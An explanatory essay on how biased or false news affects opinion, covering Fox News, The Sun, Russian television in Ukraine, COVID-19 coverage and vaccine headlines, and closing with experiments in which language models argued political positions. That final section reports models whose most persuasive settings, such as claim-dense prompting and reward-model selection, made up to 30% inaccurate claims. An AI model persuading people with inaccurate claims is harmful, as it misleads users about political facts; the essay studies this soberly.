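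The studies of votes don't show how accurate these channels were. Martin and Yurukoglu measured slant by comparing each channel's phrases with those of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, but a presenter can use a partisan phrase in a true sentence. "Death tax", for example, was a typically Republican phrase in 2000. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of distorted or exaggerated claims on both channels. On Fox, Sean Hannity repeatedly said that Barack Obama's health care law set up "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment, and Tucker Carlson called climate change a liberal invention. On MSNBC, Rachel Maddow said new abortion restrictions in Ohio would require "mandatory vaginal probes". Both networks have successfully argued in court that viewers would not take a host's exaggerations as statements of fact. These examples show that each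 channel has broadcast misleading claims, but not how often, or which channel did so more. They also date from 2013 and later, well after the elections in the table.

### British newspapers

Newspapers seldom change sides, which makes their influence hard to separate from their readers' existing politics. Four British papers switched to Labour before the 1997 general election: *The Sun*, the *Daily Star*, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*. The most important was *The Sun*, a tabloid with the country's largest circulation. It had strongly supported the Conservatives but endorsed Tony Blair's Labour Party at the start of the campaign. Its owner, Rupert Murdoch, reportedly ordered the switch, partly in return for assurances from Blair on Europe and media regulation.

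In *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media* (2009), Ladd and Lenz studied four British newspapers that switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election. They used a survey that interviewed the same people four times before the switch and again after the election, and compared 211 voters who had been reading one of the four papers with 1,382 who read other papers or none. Because they knew what people read in 1996, they could rule out that Labour converts had picked up *The Sun* after it changed sides. They also matched readers with similar people in the other group. Depending on the method, they estimate that the papers persuaded between 10% and 25% of their readers to vote Labour.

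These effects are large, but the sample is small, and they amount to roughly 20 to 50 of the 211 readers. An earlier study by Pippa Norris and colleagues found no effect from *The Sun*'s switch, but its first interviews took place after the papers had announced their endorsements, so it could have missed readers who had already changed their minds. Ladd and Lenz cannot separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the friendlier coverage that came with it.

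Nothing suggests that the papers became more or less accurate when they changed party. *The Sun*'s campaign coverage concentrated on Blair's leadership and the Conservative prime minister's weakness, and largely ignored policy. The headline "IT MUST BE YOU", addressed to Blair, contains no claim that a fact-checker could mark true or false. A traditionally right-wing paper also moved votes to the left, so the effect cannot be unique to conservative messages.

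*The Sun* lost most of its readers in Liverpool and the surrounding area of Merseyside because it published false allegations about how Liverpool fans behaved during the Hillsborough disaster, a stadium crush in April 1989 that killed 97 of them. Many people in Merseyside stopped buying the paper and never went back. Its estimated daily sale there fell from about 55,000 copies to 12,000, according to UnHerd (2019), though the publisher released no regional figures.

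*The Sun* went on to campaign against the European Union for years. Wyer, in *Does Biased Media Coverage Affect Public Opinion?*, notes that it also spread myths, such as the claim that the EU wanted to ban bendy bananas. Foos and Bischof, in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, therefore treated the boycott as a natural experiment on Euroscepticism, or opposition to the EU. Using an annual survey of British attitudes, they estimated in an early version of the study that the boycott had reduced Euroscepticism in Merseyside by around 11 percentage points, according to Press Gazette. UnHerd gives a range of 8 to 15 points.

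These figures are hard to explain by lost readers alone. If two or three people read each copy, a fall of 43,000 copies means about 110,000 fewer readers, in an area with roughly 1.1 million adults. Nearly all of those former readers would have had to change their views to produce an 11-point shift. More people than that would have read the paper at some point over three decades, and readers influence their friends and families, so the true effect could be substantial. But anything else that made Merseyside friendlier to the EU than the comparison areas after 1989, such as European development money, could have inflated the estimate.

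The boycott is an unusual case in which a reputation for falsehood greatly reduced a source's influence, because people stopped reading the paper. Elsewhere in England, where the same false story caused less anger, people kept reading *The Sun*.

### Russian television in Ukraine

The Russian government's television channels had an obvious political interest in Ukraine in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and supported an armed separatist movement in the east. That March, Ukraine ordered its cable networks to stop carrying Russian channels. openDemocracy reports that the weekly reach of one channel, Rossiya 1, fell from almost 19% in 2012 to around 9%. Some homes near the border could still pick up Russian broadcasts with an ordinary aerial.

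*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) examined how Russian television affected Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. Because of hills and other terrain, some settlements received a good signal while their neighbours received none. The study compared how these places voted and surveyed residents about what they watched and believed. On average, Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian candidates and parties. The survey suggests that it changed attitudes and did not merely bring existing supporters to the polls.

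The average effect combines opposite reactions. Voters who had supported pro-Russian candidates moved further in that direction, while voters hostile to Russia either did not respond or moved away from it. The total effect was pro-Russian because the border region had long leaned that way, and the same broadcasts could have had no effect or backfired in western Ukraine. This pattern fits Zaller's account, in which people resist messages they recognise as conflicting with their leanings. It also suggests that obvious bias protects people who already distrust a source better than it protects people inclined to agree with it.

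In a later article, *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire?*, the two researchers warn that this widens political divisions. But their comparison measures the effect of receiving Russian television as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of false reports from that of true but selective reports or hostile commentary.

### The trouble with comparing whole outlets

We cannot predict from the studies above how many votes would change if Fox News halved its error rate but kept its hosts, choice of stories and loyal audience. The studies compare people who received more or less of an entire outlet, or who read a paper that changed sides, so they cannot separate the effect of falsehoods from that of slant, topic choice, repetition and trust built up over years. When an inaccurate outlet changes votes, this disproves the idea that audiences simply ignore unreliable sources,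 but it does not show that the errors changed the votes, because the true stories may have had most of the effect.

Outlets without the same reputation for falsehood provide a comparison. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) examines the only national television channel in Russia that was independent of the government during the 1999 parliamentary election. About three quarters of the population could receive it. Its availability reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, far more than the measured effect of Fox on any one election. Independence isn't the same as accuracy, and Russian voters had weaker party loyalties than Americans, but the result shows that a channel can have a very large effect without being a state propaganda outlet.

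In *Does The Media Matter?*, Bergan, Gerber and Karlan randomly gave some people in Virginia a free subscription to the *Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times* before the state's 2005 election for governor. Neither paper affected political knowledge, stated opinions or turnout. Martin and Yurukoglu summarise the published result as showing that receiving either paper increased support for the Democratic candidate. If a conservative paper can help a Democrat, even the direction of an outlet's slant does not reliably predict its effect.

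Just as the Fox studies can't show that Fox's errors won Republican votes, MSNBC's weaker results can't show that it was too accurate, or too inaccurate, to win Democratic ones. There is some evidence that MSNBC has influence too. Galletta and Ash used channel positions in *How Cable News Reshaped Local Government* and found that exposure to Fox led to smaller local government budgets and exposure to MSNBC to larger ones. A later experiment that paid Fox viewers to watch CNN shows more clearly what an outlet leaves out, but it also changed many things at once. To get closer to the effect of accuracy, researchers need two sources that are alike in almost everything except what they say about one important fact.

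### Two Fox hosts and the coronavirus

The closest real-world case comes from early 2020. *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* ran back to back on Fox News and were the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States, with about four million daily viewers each. Both supported most of Trump's policies. Bursztyn and colleagues analysed transcripts from 2019 and found that the two programmes were more alike in topics and language than almost any other pair on Fox or MSNBC.

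Then their coverage of COVID-19 diverged. Carlson spent much of his 28 January programme on the virus and kept warning about it throughout February. Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, and then played down the danger and accused Democrats of using the virus against Trump. To measure the difference, the researchers had five people read each transcript and judge whether the programme presented the virus as likely to cause many deaths or serious illnesses. Carlson's programme scored higher than Fox's other evening programmes for almost the whole period. Hannity's scored lower until mid-March, when his coverage caught up.

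The team surveyed Republicans aged 55 or over on 3 April, and 1,045 of them watched Fox at least once a week. Compared with viewers of other Fox programmes, Hannity's viewers reported changing their behaviour four to five days later and Carlson's three to four days earlier. By 1 March, Carlson's viewers were 11.7 percentage points more likely to have changed their behaviour, and Hannity's were 11.2 points less likely. In February, the changes were mostly washing hands more often, keeping a distance from others and avoiding large events.

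Survey answers can't establish that the programmes caused this, because people who didn't want to worry about the virus may have preferred *Hannity*, and people may misremember when they started being careful. The researchers therefore looked at cases and deaths in each county. In a simple comparison that controlled for income, age, health, politics and general Fox viewing, counties with one standard deviation more viewing of *Hannity* relative to Carlson's programme had 4% more deaths on 28 March and 9% more on 11 April.

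The researchers then tried to isolate viewing that had nothing to do with a preference for either host. In some counties, more people have their televisions on during Hannity's hour, and where Fox is popular, many of them will watch Hannity. So they multiplied the share of households watching television at that hour, excluding Fox viewers, by Fox's local audience share at other times. They also controlled separately for evening viewing habits and Fox's popularity, so the estimate depends on the combination of the two rather than on either one alone.

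By this method, the same difference in viewing led to 26% more deaths on 28 March, 38% more on 4 April and 33% more on 11 April, though the last figure is only weakly significant. The timing supports the researchers' explanation. The gap between the programmes peaked in mid-February, the gap in behaviour about two weeks later, the gap in cases about two weeks after that, and the gap in deaths after another two weeks. A lasting difference between the two audiences would not easily produce this sequence.

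The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. For 28 March, the second method's estimate is more than six times the first's. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the first method, a simple comparison, gives too low an estimate because of errors in the viewing data, and that the second may give more weight to counties with older people. Death counts were still low in many counties, so a large percentage could mean few deaths. When the researchers left out five states with major early outbreaks, the estimate shrank and was only weakly significant.

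The estimates may also include the effects of other Fox programmes, because people whose habits led them to *Hannity* may have watched more or less of those too. This is less worrying because the estimates stayed stable under two alternative versions of the method. The explanation of how viewing led to illness is also partly a guess. Phone location data suggest that greater exposure to *Hannity* reduced the share of people staying at home by at most 0.8 percentage points, and a second set of phone data showed no statistically significant effect. The researchers think hand washing and distancing mattered more, but they had no county-level measure of either. Finally, the study compares the two hosts with each other, so it cannot establish whether Hannity caused extra deaths, Carlson prevented some, or both.

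Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence that television coverage changed behaviour, with serious consequences. It is less clearly evidence about accuracy. Its first version was titled *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), but the readers of the transcripts rated how serious the programmes made the virus sound, and nobody calculated the share of claims that were true. On many days Hannity did not mention the virus, so he made no false claims about it. In February, politicians and news outlets of all leanings, and even Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, were suggesting that the United States would probably contain it. The hosts therefore differed partly in agenda-setting and framing, and partly in predictions that nobody could yet check.

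Viewers seem to treat opinion programmes as sources of fact. In December 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues offered 500 Republicans who watched Fox and 500 Democrats who watched MSNBC a reward for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate on a certain date. Before guessing, participants could choose a clip from a news programme or an opinion programme on their own channel. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers chose opinion, and raising the reward from $10 to $100 made no difference. The news programmes were more likely to mention the statistics, and people who chose them guessed better, though those people may have been better informed to begin with. Most viewers of each channel believed that an opinion programme would be at least as informative as the news.

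Viewers' trust in a programme can help or harm them. Carlson's viewers took precautions earlier, apparently because they believed his warning, which turned out to be right. Later in the pandemic, he gave airtime to a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had created the virus as a weapon, a claim US intelligence agencies rejected. An accuracy score for his programme would average the two claims, although only the warning gave viewers a reason to start washing their hands in February.

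## Do false claims do more than true but selective ones?

Studies of whole outlets cannot isolate the effect of falsehoods. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand came closer in a 2024 *Science* study of COVID-19 vaccine stories. They measured how individual headlines changed people's willingness to get vaccinated and combined the results with data on how many Facebook users had seen each story. They estimated that the falsehoods fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view, but that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine did 46 times as much harm in total.

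### One headline at a time

VaccineNation, a vaccine news site, describes the two experiments behind this estimate. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine stories that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and afterwards how willing they were to get vaccinated. A single false story lowered that willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect was similar across age groups and political parties but varied a lot from story to story, and being false did not by itself make a story lower willingness.

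To find out what lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, the researchers showed 10,122 other Americans headlines from 90 widely shared articles about the vaccine. A separate group rated each headline on how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine harmed or helped people's health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. Headlines from low-quality sites and mainstream outlets did not differ significantly in their effects. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how harmful each headline made the vaccine sound.

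False stories most likely worked because they were alarming. Someone who invents a story can make it as alarming as they like, while an honest reporter is limited to what happened. But the researchers compared different headlines rather than true and false versions of the same one, so other differences between the headlines may have contributed.

### Multiplying by the audience

The total impact of a message is its exposure multiplied by its effect per exposure. Suppose a platform has 100 million users. One million of them see a false post about microchips in the vaccine, which lowers their willingness to get vaccinated by 1.5 points. Fifty million see a true headline about a death, which lowers theirs by 0.3 points. Across all users, the false post lowers average willingness by 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 points, and the true headline lowers it by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points. The true headline does ten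 times as much harm, even though it is only a fifth as persuasive, because fifty times as many people see it.

Allen, Watts and Rand estimated the total effect of 13,206 links about the COVID-19 vaccine from the first three months of 2021. They could not test every link, so they predicted each one's effect using the experimental results, crowd ratings and language-processing software, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They then multiplied each prediction by the number of times Facebook users had seen the link.

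The links had 2.7 billion views. Those that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million, or 0.3%, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota. Flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 points per American Facebook user, and unflagged sceptical links by 2.28 points. The estimate for flagged links roughly matches the first experiment. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so there was about one view of a flagged link for every 27 users. An average effect of 0.05 points per user then implies about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5 points in the experiment.

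The most viewed story came from the *Chicago Tribune*. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the CDC, the US public health agency, was looking into the cause. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but more than 90% of people on social media read only the headline, according to Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*. Everything in the headline was true, but it left out that, with millions of people getting vaccinated, some would have died within two weeks for unrelated reasons.

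### How far to trust the factor of 46

Facebook deliberately showed flagged links to fewer people, so their low number of views may partly reflect successful moderation. Without it, false stories could have done much more harm. Some unflagged links may also have been false, since fact-checkers never looked at most of the links. The data cover only links and miss false claims spread through photos, videos and plain text. The researchers therefore call their estimate of the total harm a lower bound.

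The total could also be too high for other reasons. People in a survey look at the headline in front of them, while Facebook users scroll past. Multiplication also counts a user's tenth alarming headline as much as her first, which would inflate the figure for unflagged stories in particular, because people saw so many more of them. The estimate that about 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated depends on a further assumption about how many people act on their stated intentions. A fall of 2.3 points among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so the researchers must have assumed that slightly more than half of the drop in intentions led to missed vaccinations.

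Even if the study overstated the effect of unflagged stories tenfold, those stories would still have done more than four times as much harm as the flagged ones.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

A single headline exposes people to much less selective coverage than a news channel they watch every evening. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the effect of this heavier exposure in 2020. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC. They invited these households to a survey and asked who would watch a different channel for money. They then randomly chose some of the volunteers to be paid $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings from 31 August to 25 September. The control group took the same surveys but wasn't paid to watch CNN.

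Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the 763 participants were mostly strong conservatives who watched about 14 hours of Fox in the evenings each week. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. Broockman and Kalla quizzed them on the programmes and paid only those who answered correctly. Participants averaged 12.4 correct answers out of 15.

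The two channels covered different events. The researchers counted 10,251 words about the severity of COVID-19 on CNN and 709 on Fox, according to Truth or Fiction. But CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that Fox gave about fifteen times as much coverage as CNN to the Abraham Accords, the agreement brokered by Trump's government in which the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain established relations with Israel. Broockman and Kalla call this selective coverage "partisan coverage filtering".

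Three days after the payments stopped, the researchers found that the CNN group had learned things that Fox seldom mentioned. They were more likely to know that Trump's campaign was taking few precautions against the virus at its rallies, and they rated COVID-19 as a more important issue. They were less likely to think that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that Joe Biden wanted to abolish all police funding. Their support for voting by mail rose, and their ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer".

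Participants' deeper commitments hardly changed. Their views on race, policing and climate change stayed about the same, their trust in Biden did not rise, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted in November. By then most had gone back to watching Fox, and two months after the payments ended, their opinions had largely returned to what they were before the experiment.

Viewers learned all this from a channel they disliked. They had heard Trump attack CNN's credibility for years, and a month of watching it did not improve their opinion of it. The Bayesian reasoning set out earlier implies that someone who really believed CNN was right only half the time should have learned nothing from it. So people may say they distrust a source while still believing much of what it reports. The viewers' opinion of Fox did change, and they became more likely to say that it would not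 cover something bad Trump had done.

This result also differs from the one in Ukraine, where voters hostile to Russia ignored Russian television or moved further away from it. Theories of motivated reasoning predict such a backlash because they hold that people defend their views against unwelcome news. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, presents the CNN result as evidence against a simple form of the theory. However, the participants had volunteered and had a financial reason to pay attention.

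The experiment is the best available evidence that selective coverage matters, but it changed more than which facts people heard. Fox had also suggested that postal voting would lead to fraud, so people who watched less of it may have heard fewer misleading claims as well as more facts from CNN. They were also exposed to commentary from CNN's hosts. The belief about Trump's rallies is the clearest case of selection, because CNN covered the lack of precautions heavily and Fox did not.

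The fading is also ambiguous. Broockman and Kalla think that Fox "replenishes" its viewers' beliefs every evening. If so, a channel's steady influence could be larger than a short experiment suggests, because viewers keep watching. But people may instead have forgotten what they learned. To tell which, the researchers would have needed a group that stopped watching CNN without going back to Fox.

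### How many people see false news?

False claims could still matter more than selective ones if people saw enough of them. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that most people see very few. Around the 2016 election, untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. When researchers included television, fake news websites made up 0.1% of the average American's media diet. Yet Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

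Part of the confusion comes from large numbers given without a total for comparison. Newspapers widely reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but those posts were 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

Averages also overstate what a typical person sees, because a few people see so much, as these figures from Budak and colleagues show.

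| Content | Heaviest consumers | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Posts by Russian influence accounts on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% |
| Extremist channels on YouTube, July to December 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016 to 2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |

If 1% of Twitter users account for 80% of exposures to dubious links, they see on average almost 400 times as many as other users. Budak and colleagues argue that many of these people seek out such material and already hold extreme views. Everyone else sees so little of it that the effects, which tend to fade quickly, have little chance to build up. The researchers also say that many claims about the harms of social media rest on correlations. Exposure to the Russian posts was not associated with changes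 in people's attitudes or votes.

The finding in the last row of the table is compatible with the Facebook study, which Watts also co-wrote. Many people see misleading headlines, even though few see much fake news. In the Facebook study, sceptical stories about vaccines had hundreds of millions of views, but those figures come from the height of the vaccine rollout and include headlines from ordinary newspapers that people merely scrolled past. Most studies of exposure count visits to a list of bad websites. This overstates exposure to falsehood, because such sites also publish true stories, but it misses every false or misleading story from a reputable outlet.

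### Small audiences and powerful people

*Scientific American* describes a vigorous dispute among researchers about misinformation, and cites a commentary in *Nature* that calls it a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

A small average effect can still be concerning because it can hide a large effect on a few people. An average fall of 0.05 points across a population could be a fall of 5 points among 1% of it. That would rarely change a national election, but it could matter a great deal if some of the 1% turn violent. Budak and colleagues themselves cite evidence that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and they want platforms to measure exposure among extremists as well as typical users.

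Small groups can also have political power. Party activists donate money and help choose candidates, and Li and Martin found that Fox helped Tea Party candidates gain donations and primary votes. A few people can spread falsehoods to many others. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) describes research on "supersharers", a small group who played an outsized part in spreading fake news on Twitter around the 2020 election.

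Politicians have a greater reach than any of these users. When a president says something false, television news carries it to millions of people who never visit a dubious website. Studies that count visits to such sites miss this exposure. Budak and colleagues regard mainstream media as a key route for false claims to reach a broad public. They also warn that their figures come mainly from the United States and Western Europe. In 2020, Facebook spent only 13% of its moderation hours outside the United States, so people elsewhere may see far more false content.

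These replies identify cases where falsehoods could do serious harm, but few include an estimate of how much. They are strongest for outcomes that depend on a few people, such as violence or the choice of a candidate. For average public opinion, reach still matters most, and partisan television has a far greater reach than fake news sites. According to another summary by PoliSciData, about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and over half of the audience are weak partisans, independents or supporters of the other party. Those viewers may be easier to persuade than the few people who seek out fake news.

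### Telling people which sites are unreliable

If people follow unreliable sources because they do not know better, a warning should help. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested this with NewsGuard's ratings in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. In May and June 2020, they offered a random group of Americans an incentive to install a browser extension that puts a green shield beside reliable news sites and a red shield beside unreliable ones in search results and social media feeds. Nearly everyone offered the incentive installed the extension, and 80% still had it running when the researchers checked in the last week. Of the 3,337 people who completed the study's two surveys, 968 let the researchers see which websites they visited.

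The labels did not measurably change how much news people read from unreliable sites, their trust in the media, or their belief in six false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out even small average effects on these beliefs.

One explanation is that there was little to improve, since more than 65% of the people whose browsing the researchers could see had not visited an unreliable site in the weeks before the experiment. Among the 10% with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were active and by 8.6% in the two weeks after NewsGuard began charging for them. Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and call it suggestive.

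People may also have barely noticed the labels. The median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, and the researchers could not see which shields appeared on anyone's screen. The labels did not change how far people trusted the media, so we can learn little from the trial about what would happen if an audience came to see a source as inaccurate. Readers in Merseyside came to see *The Sun* that way after its false Hillsborough story, and most of them stopped buying it. That story was about their own neighbours, which made it a much stronger signal than a coloured shield.

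Even a label that everyone noticed and believed would not have helped with selective coverage. Fox News and CNN both had green shields.

### When a source is mostly true

Suppose twenty facts bear on whether a mayor has done a good job, ten in her favour and ten against. A newspaper accurately reports nine of the good ones and one of the bad ones. A reader who takes these as a fair sample will conclude that the mayor's record is 90% good, and checking all ten claims will only make him more confident. To correct for the bias, he would have to know how the newspaper chooses its stories, which he can't learn from the stories it prints.

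In the vaccine experiments, headlines from mainstream outlets had no significantly greater effect than those from low-quality sites. This gives little support to the idea that a reputation for accuracy makes selective coverage more influential, though it could in principle, because readers have less reason to doubt it. Reputable sources have a clearer advantage in that more people see what they publish.

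A large audience only matters if the selection leans consistently one way. If the newspaper leaves out the mayor's successes one week and her failures the next, the effects on its readers will roughly cancel out. But if it always leaves out her failures, even a tiny effect per story can add up across millions of readers. The same is true of an AI assistant whose answers regularly omit the same side of an issue. Much also depends on whether people hear the missing facts elsewhere. The Fox viewers heard them for a month, which made them more doubtful that Fox would tell them when Trump had done something wrong.

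## What makes AI arguments persuasive, and do their errors help?

An AI model's success at changing someone's mind about politics depends largely on how many factual claims it makes. Models that make more claims also tend to get a larger share of them wrong. The experiments do not support the suggestion in some press accounts that the falsehoods are what persuade people, but they do not rule out that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one.

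### The largest experiments

Most of the evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025 and published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Press reports usually mention 77,000 participants, but that is the approximate number of responses.

Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statements again. The models argued for 707 positions, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and housing. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but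 they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

The researchers randomly varied which model each participant talked to, which of eight strategies the model followed and whether it had information about the participant. The models ranged from very small open-source systems to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most advanced available in May 2025. Across these conditions, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points.

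Some participants instead read a 200-word argument by the same model. GPT-4o's text moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's text moved opinion by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. Earlier, smaller studies had found no clear advantage for conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments had far more participants, so they could detect a 3-point difference that a smaller study might miss.

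The effects also lasted longer than those of most campaign advertisements. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. For an initial effect of 9 points, that leaves between 3 and 4.

### Why more claims persuade more

One of the eight strategies, telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies drawn from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views.

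To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims in each conversation, as a measure of its information density. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims also changed opinions more, by an average of 0.30 points for each extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained for public use.

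However, the researchers randomly assigned strategies, not numbers of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject, so one more fact would not necessarily add 0.30 points. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also imprecise because there were only eight strategies to compare. It was estimated at 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99.

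Many people have worried more about personalisation, in which a model adapts its argument to what it knows about the listener. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in later experiments also the participant's age, education, party and other details. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point.

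Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computing power adding about 1.6 points, but later training could matter more. GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinion by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also trained a "reward model" to predict which reply would most change a participant's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source Llama models and made a small one about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

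### Persuasive settings and accuracy

A model with web search checked the 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But accuracy fell under several of the settings that made models more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under the other strategies it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

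The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, strategy, training and personalisation. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate. In the average condition, the models made 5.6 claims and 16.0% were inaccurate. Many articles give 29.7% instead of 30.0%, a figure from the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues.

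Some of the decline in accuracy could come from the scoring. The researchers checked the scores against two professional fact-checkers using 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o, but accuracy fell most in newer models, which made many more claims. A score of exactly 50 out of 100 also counted as inaccurate. If the checking model gave middling scores to obscure claims it could not confirm, fact-heavy conversations would have looked less accurate than they were. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole decline, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

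The political communication researchers Vargiu and Nai concluded in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that persuasion and accuracy seem to trade off. That is true of several comparisons in the British experiments, but not all.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
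| Reward model added to Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models trained on successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Llama told to fabricate, compared with told to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model made Llama much more persuasive but slightly less accurate. Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations made it more accurate without measurably changing its persuasiveness. If persuasion depended on errors, that training should have made the model less persuasive.

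### Are the errors a cause or a byproduct?

The most persuasive conversations had more false claims, but they also had more true ones. Multiplying the averages gives about 7 false claims and 16 true ones, compared with 1 false and 5 true in an average conversation. Either kind of claim, or both, could have made these conversations more persuasive. The model may have added bad evidence because it had to produce so many facts that it ran out of good ones. David Rand, who worked on the study, gave this explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, where he said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

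In one test of whether false claims make AI more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. With ten claims per conversation, that replaces one true claim with a false one in every four conversations, on average. Even if a true claim added 0.30 points and a false one added twice that, the effect would have grown by less than 0.1 points, which is too small for the experiment to have detected.

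The second test used all the experimental conditions. The researchers fitted an equation of the form

change in opinion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (false claims)

Here, b is the change associated with one more true claim. A false claim counts in both terms, so it is associated with a change of b + c, which makes c the difference between a false claim and a true one. The value of c was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments, so having more false claims did not predict more persuasion once the researchers held the total number of claims constant.

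This is good evidence against falsehoods being especially persuasive, but it does not show that they have no effect. If true and false claims each add 0.30 points, c is exactly zero, but removing six false claims without replacing them would still reduce persuasion by 1.8 points. Errors could help by adding to the number of claims, which makes a case look better supported than it is. The Bayesian argument from earlier would explain this, since someone in a nine-minute conversation can rarely check whether a claim is true. A more direct test would forbid the model to make false claims and measure how much less persuasive it becomes.

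Press accounts have often blurred these distinctions. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), the most persuasive arguments made by AI "tend to be the least accurate", but the study compared settings, each covering many conversations, and did not rank individual arguments. The headline of Petrova's *AI can change political opinions* (2025) attributes the effect to "flooding voters with real and fabricated facts", which suggests that the fabrications themselves contribute. Science News ran the subheading "AIs are equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". This would fit the equation above, but failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and no experiment compared a truthful model with one that mostly lied.

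Scientific American wrote that bots can shift attitudes "even if what the bots claim is wrong". This is closer to the evidence, because conversations that contained errors did change minds. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello correctly noted that neither the *Science* paper nor a companion study in *Nature* claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

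### Chatbots in three election campaigns

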